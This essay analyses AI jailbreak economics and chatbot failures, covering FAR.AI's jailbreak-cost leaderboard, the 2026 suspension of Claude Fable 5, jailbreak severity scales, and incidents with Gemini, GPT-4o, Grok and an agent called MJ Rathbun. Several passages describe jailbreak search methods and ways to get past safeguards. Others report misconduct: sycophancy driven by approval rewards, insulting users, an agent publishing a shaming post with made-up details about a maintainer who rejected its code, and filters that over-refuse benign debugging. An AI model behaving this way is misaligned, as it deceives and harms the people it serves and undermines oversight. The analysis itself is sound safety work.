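| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure comes from the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). That amount is about 245 times the cost for Grok and 51 times the cost for Gemini.

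The results in the expert column are more worrying. About one in 16 random attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks, so he would typically have needed one or two tries. On Gemini 3.1 Pro he would have needed about two. The prices of $58 and $278 therefore apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit but no experience using it. Someone with the toolkit and some experience would pay much less, and someone with neither would first have to build the tools.

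The public announcement made the result sound somewhat worse than it was. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". But the technical report counts an attack as universal if it works in a single domain, and most of the attacks found by random search worked in only one. The announcement also puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24. The overall cost can be higher than the cost for one domain because of how the calculation treats jailbreaks that work in several.

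It also claims that FAR.AI tested the models under identical conditions, which isn't quite right. FAR.AI first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, and Grok and Gemini at a high one. Timm and colleagues think that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol easier to attack, which makes it slightly more impressive that they resisted.

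Grading is a larger problem. Three automatic graders scored each answer, and the team checked them against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders rarely raised a false alarm (2.3%), but they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If they missed successes evenly across attacks, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%. The misses can't have been even, because hundreds of attacks on Grok and Gemini passed. But a universal jailbreak with a true success rate just above 75% could easily have failed the test, so the two zeros are a little less certain.

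No one checked whether the answers were correct. The human graders were red-teamers without training in the weapons fields, and they looked for specific, consistent instructions that an expert could assess. In Anthropic's tests, some jailbreaks had made the model's answers much less accurate, so some of what Grok and Gemini produced may have been wrong. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable. They also point out, reasonably, that a loss of accuracy couldn't explain a gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

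The older models in the test bear on Pope's forecast. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors. The ten biological ones that the expert's attacks had found in Grok 4.3 were gone in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four fields. In July 2026, then, a model's developer predicted its robustness much better than its age did. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI.

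Pope predicted that models would become safer with scale. Some companies' models have become safer over time, but xAI's newer model was not reliably safer. The evidence is also mixed on FAR.AI's fear of a lasting lag. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its review of its work in 2025, FAR.AI described each generation as more robust than the last but saw no technical solution to many of the problems it found. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it claimed that every weakness found in its new test already had a known defence. That was partly because the test used only known kinds of attack, but the claim is still much more hopeful than FAR.AI's position in 2023.

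### What a lower bound shows

FAR.AI's search did not find a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, so the $14,000 is not the price of breaking that model.

What a failed search can provide is a limit. Let *q* be the share of all possible random attacks from the toolkit that would work on Fable 5. If *q* were 0.3%, then 1,000 random attacks would all fail only about one time in twenty:

$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 0.05$$

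So after 1,000 failures, it's fairly safe to say that fewer than one attack in 330 works. Somebody searching this way should then expect to spend at least 330 times the cost of trying one attack. FAR.AI's calculation uses the same basic idea but is more elaborate, with a correction for near-duplicate attacks.

The limit depends on how many attempts the testers made. With 10,000 failures instead of 1,000, the same reasoning would give fewer than one in 3,300, and the minimum cost would rise about tenfold without any change to the model. The true cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method might be $15,000 or $15 million, or there might be none to find. So equal limits for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that the two are equally robust.

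The famous gap is also smaller when measured in attacks instead of dollars. One in 16 random attacks succeeded against Grok, compared with fewer than one in 330 against the two strong models, a difference of at least twentyfold. The dollar cost also depends on the price of trying an attack on each model, which has little to do with how good the safeguards are. Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the order of the models, so the leaderboard is more useful for its ranking than for its dollar amounts.

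The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to attackers who search as FAR.AI did, with attacks fixed in advance. The team left out methods that learn from the target's replies because running them against so many requests would have cost too much. It noted that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. A human expert also learns from each failure. FAR.AI's zeros therefore don't contradict AISI's finding that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak, and they don't refute Pliny.

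The result is still informative, because most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot do roughly what FAR.AI's computer did, though they give up sooner. They find something on a forum, alter it a bit and see if it works. In December 2022 that was enough to jailbreak ChatGPT for free. By July 2026, 1,500 attacks built from similar public material had failed to produce a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the most dangerous fields. Alexander's forecast was about these people, and it seems to have held up for these two models.

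The estimate also covers only the cost of discovering a method. Once the method is published, other people can copy it until the developer blocks it. Even $14,000 is little for a government or a criminal gang. The safeguard must therefore be quick to repair as well as expensive to break, but FAR.AI measured only the cost of breaking it.

FAR.AI emphasised that an attacker can also switch models. If Claude refuses to help with an explosive, Grok might still help. How much this undermines Claude's safeguards depends on whether the more easily jailbroken model is capable enough to be useful, which the leaderboard doesn't measure.

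### Models anyone can download

All four models on the leaderboard run on their developers' own computers. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights the developer has published. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025), an article on OpenAI's release of two such models, argues that after publishing the weights, a developer can no longer enforce safeguards or withdraw access.

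People can also remove the safety training from an open-weight model by training the model further. A dollar cost per jailbreak hardly applies here, since someone with the weights doesn't have to find a prompt that gets past the safety training.

Open-weight models also did worse in the Gray Swan tests, where nobody had tampered with the models. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did badly on prompt injection, are both open-weight. iAfrica quotes Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, telling reporters that a business hosting such a model itself would want to know that it had "reasonable alignment built in". An agent that follows strangers' instructions is a practical danger to that business, even if nobody asks it about weapons.

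Publishing a model's weights has benefits, including for safety research, because outsiders can study the whole model. It also limits how much the best filters can help. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, a dangerous skill that Anthropic or OpenAI manages to block will be available without that protection in about a year, unless developers of open models leave it out or find a way to remove it permanently.

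To build FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, Timm and colleagues needed hundreds of realistic requests for help with weapons and computer attacks, and examples of harmful answers to grade against. They got both from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. They then used three more open-weight models to rate the requests, because commercial models kept refusing.

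## The Fable 5 suspension and the grading of jailbreaks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by the night of 12 June nobody could use it. The US government had learned of a jailbreak and placed the model under export controls, which restrict who outside a country may have a sensitive technology. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with an extra filter. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks at the time.

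### How the model went offline

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive computer security, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards would therefore be able to use the same hacking ability.

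On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the report showed how they had jailbroken the model and reached abilities that Axios' sources considered a threat to national security. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is an odd source for such a complaint because it is a major investor in Anthropic. The company said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, a person close to the White House told Semafor that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration about the jailbreak.

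Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

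### The case for the suspension

The government gave no details of its concern in the directive, so its case has to be pieced together from statements by unnamed officials and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none of them surpassed the level Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first harden its own national security systems. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and thought the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix it. He denied that the order was linked to the company's earlier disputes with the administration and thought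 the matter would be easy to resolve.

Even if the jailbreak produced nothing dangerous, one could reasonably argue that it was evidence that Fable 5's filters may have had other weaknesses. The model had been out for two days. If Amazon's researchers could get past its filters at one point, officials might well wonder what a hostile intelligence service could do in six months, given how good the model was at hacking.

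But Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. A ban on foreign nationals is also a strange way to fix a faulty safeguard, since American criminals could still have used the jailbreak.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The demonstration Anthropic had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak.

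Anthropic later ran wider tests and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, identified the same flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the questions that people defending a system normally ask, and that the model was meant to help them. Her judgement carries some weight, although Anthropic had shown her the report.

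Anthropic's account changed a little between June and July. It first mentioned only the finding of flaws. On 30 June it added the exploit code, but still described the work as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". In July it published a list of what Fable 5's filters are for, which included exploit development among the activities it expects to block because they are risky, even though professionals do them every day. On the face of it, then, one of the answers in Amazon's report was of a kind that Anthropic itself meant to block. "Routine" was a generous description of that answer, although the demonstration wasn't very dangerous, since Haiku 4.5 can also write it.

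Anthropic also suspected that no developer could currently make a model resist every jailbreak, and thought that somebody would probably find a universal one for Fable 5 eventually. It had therefore relied on *defence in depth*, meaning several imperfect safeguards layered together. These were safety training, filters and a search of past conversations for signs of misuse. To make that search possible, Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a change that it said had real drawbacks with customers.

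Some invented numbers show why this can work. Suppose that training stops 80% of a certain kind of attack, the filters stop 99% of the attacks that remain, and monitoring catches nine in ten of the successful attackers before they have what they need. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that get through all of them is

$$0.2 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0002$$

or one in 5,000. Real layers don't fail independently, because a request disguised well enough to fool the model may fool the filter too. The true figure would be worse, perhaps much worse, but still far better than for any one layer alone.

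Before the release, testers inside and outside Anthropic had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI also found none in the tests it published in July, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but Anthropic had added the new filter by then.

Anthropic complained that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. This is probably true, though it may sound self-serving, because by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are far worse than narrow ones, in every system it had tested. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a law that set out a fair and open procedure for doing so, which the administration didn't have on 12 June.

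### The extra filter

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back by training another safeguard classifier to target the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same flaws, so a person who repeats Amazon's requests may still get much the same list from it, unless its own safeguards refuse. Blocking this particular technique therefore removed very little danger. The arrangement does make sense given Anthropic's stated purpose, which was to keep people away from what only Fable 5 can do.

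Anthropic admitted that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. Anthropic's July list includes debugging and fixing known flaws among the benign activities that the filters are not supposed to block.

Some of this over-refusal was deliberate from the start. Anthropic sets its filter to block safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, so that an attacker who gets slightly past it still reaches nothing harmful. It calls this band of blocked safe requests the *safety margin*, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Users were already complaining about the refusals before the suspension. In the company's view, Amazon's technique had got into the safety margin but no further, so Anthropic closed a gap in the margin and made the model less useful to people fixing bugs.

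Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is fair, the government suspended a model whose original safeguards its own specialists later rated highly.

The administration approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for some US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first presumably because the government knew exactly who would be using it. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", since no company would now want to cross the White House. The formal rules that followed were milder. In August the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models,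 which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as voluntary.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Engineers can grade software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has been in use for about two decades. Jailbreaks had no equivalent. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it proposed to develop one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explicitly compared the proposed system to CVSS.

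Anthropic published a draft in July. Its *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four things and adds up the scores:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, where misuse would have severe consequences.
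- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack once he knows it.
- *Discoverability* is how easily he could learn the technique. A published jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work gets 0.

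The capability score also depends on reliability. If a jailbroken model lists many supposed flaws and only some are real, the score is lower because an attacker needs expertise to pick out the real ones.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy or popular it is. Otherwise the total score gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but never lower. They might raise it if one answer revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak. The ban on lowering should stop a company from playing down an awkward result after scoring, but a company could still get a CJS-0 rating by giving a jailbreak of its own model a zero for capability gain.

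Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021, to show why timing matters. If a jailbroken model had discovered the flaw then, when no other tool could, that would have been serious. A jailbroken model that finds it today gets CJS-0, because every scanner can now detect it.

Amazon's jailbreak would also get CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, since other models could do everything it produced. That grade deserves some suspicion, because Anthropic proposed the scale and benefits from having the jailbreak rated as minor. The principle is still sensible, because blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere doesn't slow them down much and hinders defenders.

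The principle makes comparisons between companies awkward. If assessors count a poorly protected rival, such as Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI jailbroke at very little cost, among the tools an attacker already has, then every advance in that model lowers the grade of jailbreaks in better protected ones. Each company could truthfully call its own jailbreaks minor because another company's model was just as easy to misuse.

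### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of a *Jailbreak Rating Framework*. It closely resembles Anthropic's draft and also covers only hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure how severe a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it.

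| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can start it with little effort and the model does the rest |
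| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most influence, and the Forum treats it as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A score of zero means that the company's usual policies and ordinary security ratings are enough to deal with a jailbreak, not that the company should ignore it.

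An invented case shows why capability gain needs this special position. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help people break into other people's devices, but a certain phrase gets it to help with one old model of office printer. The phrase is widely shared on a popular forum. A beginner can paste it in and the chatbot does the rest, slightly faster than existing free tools. This jailbreak might score 1 for capability gain, 0 for scope, 3 for deployment and 3 for discovery, for a total of 7 out of 12.

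Suppose that a well-funded team spends months on another jailbreak. Only an expert can operate it, but it makes the model as good at many unrelated kinds of attack as it would be without safeguards. It scores 3, 3, 0 and 0, for a total of 6. Simple addition would wrongly rank the printer trick as more urgent. Using capability gain as both a ceiling and a floor keeps the printer trick from rising far however popular the phrase becomes, and keeps the team's jailbreak from dropping far merely because it was hard to find. If the free tools were just as fast as the chatbot, the printer trick would score 0 for capability gain and would hardly matter.

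The final rating therefore depends mostly on capability gain, the hardest score to judge. Anyone can check whether a phrase is on an online forum, but to score capability gain, an assessor has to know what the best available tools can do that month and what the model would do without its safeguards. The developer knows how the model would behave without safeguards much better than outsiders do. The companies that support the Forum also develop the models that assessors would grade with its framework. That doesn't make the framework wrong, but independent assessors would need access to the models without safeguards to use it properly.

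The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework before then. Kumari notes in *Explained* that the Forum also planned to test this version on different jailbreaks. She adds that Microsoft, a Forum member, advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as whether anyone gained unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. Consequences are easier to establish than capability gain, but a company can't wait for them before deciding how quickly to fix a jailbreak.

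A scale is also useful only if reports reach the people who can act on them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports about Fable 5 and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak can report it through that programme, but probably can't reach the White House at short notice.

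### Severity and control

In the months after ChatGPT's release, people drew broad conclusions from the existence of jailbreaks, regardless of how much harm they could do. In December 2022, Scott Alexander took them as proof that companies couldn't control their models. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the user was controlling the model instead. The June 2026 order came close to turning Alexander's view into policy, since one narrow jailbreak was enough to suspend the model for all its users.

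The grading scales are a clear improvement for deciding what to fix first and when a government should step in. They don't settle the older dispute, because a harmless jailbreak can still be good evidence about whether developers can control their models. If these scales had existed in 2022 and covered more than hacking, the DAN prompt would have scored nearly full marks for ease and about zero for capability gain. Alexander could have accepted that grade without changing his mind, because he was worried about whether the best training available did what its developers wanted.

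Amazon's jailbreak gives his point some support. Before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards and made those safeguards the strongest it had ever applied. Two days after the launch, Amazon reported by phone a technique that Anthropic itself called relatively simple. But Anthropic had expected failures of this kind and built the safety margin to absorb them, and by its own account the margin worked.

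Grades could also fall steadily without developers gaining any control. Both scales measure a jailbreak against the other tools available, so the same jailbreak on the same model gets a lower grade each time a rival releases a better tool, even if no safeguard has improved. Both scales also apply only to attacks, so they don't cover failures like Sydney scolding an ordinary user over a film showing.

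## Erratic chatbots after Sydney: Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok

A scale for grading jailbreaks doesn't cover a chatbot that turns on an ordinary user. In 2023 nobody knew whether Sydney was the first of many such chatbots or a one-off. If it misbehaved because Microsoft had skipped RLHF, as Gwern Branwen thought, companies that trained their chatbots properly had little to worry about. Between November 2024 and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI all had embarrassing failures with chatbots that nobody had jailbroken in the usual sense. The causes varied a good deal. The most informative case was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was much too agreeable.

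### Hostile messages without a known cause

In November 2024 a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan asked Google's chatbot Gemini for help with homework about the difficulties ageing adults face. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini told him, "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed." It called him a stain on the universe and asked him to die. His sister, who was sitting next to him, said they were both "thoroughly freaked out". She worried about what the message might have done to someone who was alone and already considering self-harm.

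The outburst was a single message. Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses, that this one broke its rules, and that it had taken action, which it didn't describe, to prevent similar ones. FOX Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* adds that Google's investigation found an isolated incident and no systemic problem, but could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit the message. Nothing in the sister's account suggests a trick. If Google couldn't tell whether someone had tricked its chatbot, it probably hadn't found the cause, so it's hard to see how it knew the problem wasn't systemic.

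"Non-sensical" is also an odd word for a message that was grammatical, coherent and addressed to the person reading it. Musk's chatbot Grok produced real nonsense in August 2026. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) describes a user who asked for a PDF and got paragraphs that began "match it without your and they two for planets". The company called this a rare, temporary glitch, though some users said it continued after they refreshed the page. Grok's garbled text showed no persona, whereas Gemini's message read like something a cruel person would write.

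A case in China in January 2026 was closer to Gemini's. A user of Yuanbao, the assistant that Tencent builds into its messaging app WeChat, wanted help with a sticker feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks. Capital News' *AI chatbot insults user, calling request ‘stupid’ and saying ‘get lost’* (2026) reports that Yuanbao abruptly insulted the user during troubleshooting. Yuanbao's account apologised, blamed a rare system anomaly and said that neither the user nor any human intervention had caused it. Tencent promised a review. The only evidence is screenshots, and the user has deleted the original post, but Tencent didn't dispute the screenshots.

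A simple explanation could account for both cases. Safety training makes spiteful text very unlikely but doesn't remove a model's ability to produce it. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so an unlikely reply will eventually appear given enough conversations. This explanation is plausible, but neither company has published anything that would confirm it.

### GPT-4o and the reward for approval

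On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was strikingly *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Users did not provoke this. OpenAI watched the reactions for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so most users had the flattering model for around four days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the update probably reached far more people than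 Sydney did.

OpenAI had completed every stage of training. After fine-tuning the model on sample answers, it used reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users liked them. The April update made several changes together, including to how the model used feedback, its memory of past chats and the freshness of its data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

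The new signal was a reasonable idea, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simplified model shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that an answer's total reward combines the main signal with users' approval, which has weight $w$:

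$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{approval}}$$

In an invented example, a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.2 and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval's weight is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The switch happens at a weight of one third. Starting from zero, two changes that each added 0.2 to approval's weight would therefore look fine alone but together would train the model to flatter. OpenAI has not published its actual numbers, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment.

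The release tests missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. These reactions included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just become part of the training, so a model trained to win approval would naturally do well. Users in the test liked the update, and OpenAI took this as a good sign.

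OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. It tracked some kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but mainly to follow overall progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some employees who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the good test results over their impression and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

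GPT-4o is a serious problem for the skipped-training defence of 2023. OpenAI had more experience with this kind of training than almost anyone, and rewards for pleasing people helped cause the failure. The optimists could answer that the training was improper because one of the rewards was badly chosen, but that would make the defence impossible to refute. A better reply is that, by OpenAI's own account, another reward had kept sycophancy down until April, so training on rewards both restrained sycophancy and helped cause it, depending on what OpenAI rewarded.

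GPT-4o's failure fits two of the pessimists' arguments fairly well. Scott Alexander had warned that training might keep replacing one fault with another, and Sam Marks had warned that human raters reward whatever looks good to them. GPT-4o's agreeable answers did score well, but Marks was thinking of a clever model that deceives its raters, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o was deceiving anyone.

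The restored version wasn't free of the problem either, and OpenAI described its answers only as "more balanced". MIRI collects press reports from 2025 of ChatGPT feeding people's delusions, and retells the case of a mechanic who had wanted help with troubleshooting and translation. ChatGPT told him that he was "the spark bearer" who had brought it to life, and that he had access to blueprints for teleporters. MIRI doesn't say which version of the model he was using, so his case can't be attributed to the April update.

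Many people enjoy a flattering chatbot, so fixing this kind of fault has a commercial cost that Microsoft did not face to the same degree with Sydney's threats. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of people who grieve when a company changes their AI companion's personality. It also describes how upset some users were when OpenAI replaced the warmer model with GPT-5. A company that listens only to its users' preferences will be under steady pressure to bring the flattery back.

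### A reward that spread

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to stop a release. Later that year it had a similar but harmless problem when its models started to mention goblins.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional setting that gave ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward for playful language, which unintentionally also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets staff examined, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without either word.

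The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response was nearly 80 times as likely to mention them as any other response. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature words also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then used some of the model's own answers as examples for later training, which would have strengthened the habit.

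OpenAI had measured a 175% rise in the word "goblin" after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but did not find this alarming. It found a much larger increase with GPT-5.4, retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so it had to add a written instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

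The goblin case harmed no one, but it is useful because its cause is better documented than those of the other cases. OpenAI identified the particular reward responsible and measured its effects, which is much more than Microsoft ever published about Sydney. OpenAI also showed that a reward aimed at one small part of a product had changed the rest.

### Grok's changed instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, which replies publicly to people who tag it on Musk's social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. The replies went on for some hours. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed Grok's system prompt without permission to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review, and have staff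 monitor the chatbot around the clock.

In this case the model mostly followed the new instruction, but in places where nobody would have wanted it to. It brought up South Africa in a conversation about baseball, which an employee told to give the company's line on South Africa would not have done.

Grok's next failure was worse. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

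xAI blamed a different change. On 7 July at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, it had updated some code that feeds instructions to the chatbot on X, and the update brought back a set of old ones by mistake. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the faulty code was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. xAI then removed the old instructions, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

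It's hard to say how much users provoked the July posts. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and some people were surely trying to get something outrageous out of it. But xAI said the old instructions had made Grok prone to adopting the views in posts it was answering, including extremist ones. That would take less than a jailbreak, since anyone who tagged Grok under a bigoted post could have provoked such a reply without meaning to.

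xAI's explanations are not very consistent. In its apology on 12 July, the company stressed that the faulty code was independent of the language model. But Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes Musk saying the same day that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He found it surprisingly hard to write instructions that avoided both MechaHitler and the progressive politics he disliked. He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

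Both explanations are probably partly right. The old instructions didn't mention Hitler, so the content must have come from the model or from posts on X. The instructions determined whether Grok would repeat it, and removing them ended the outburst. Musk's failed attempts suggest that small differences in wording could still change the model's behavior greatly in either direction.

Web searches also began to affect Grok's answers about itself. According to xAI's explanation, relayed by Willison (2025), the newly released Grok 4 searched the internet when asked for its surname because it had none, found the viral posts, and answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompts again, instructing the model not to look up the views of Musk, xAI or Grok, which MIRI calls an awkward patch. Branwen had described the same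 problem with Bing's web searches in February 2023.

The July repairs did not end reports of hateful posts from Grok. In March 2026, Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) relayed a Sky News report that X was urgently investigating a new set. Users had prompted these posts, so they are weaker evidence of what Grok does unprompted. Reuters could not verify the video that came with the report.

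### An agent with a personality file

These chatbots could only write replies, but in February 2026 an AI agent that could act on its own online published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python graphing library. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had offered a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh turned it down, partly because matplotlib requires human involvement in contributions and partly because he had set that task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him and wrote a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, which made accusations meant to shame him into accepting the code and included some made-up details.

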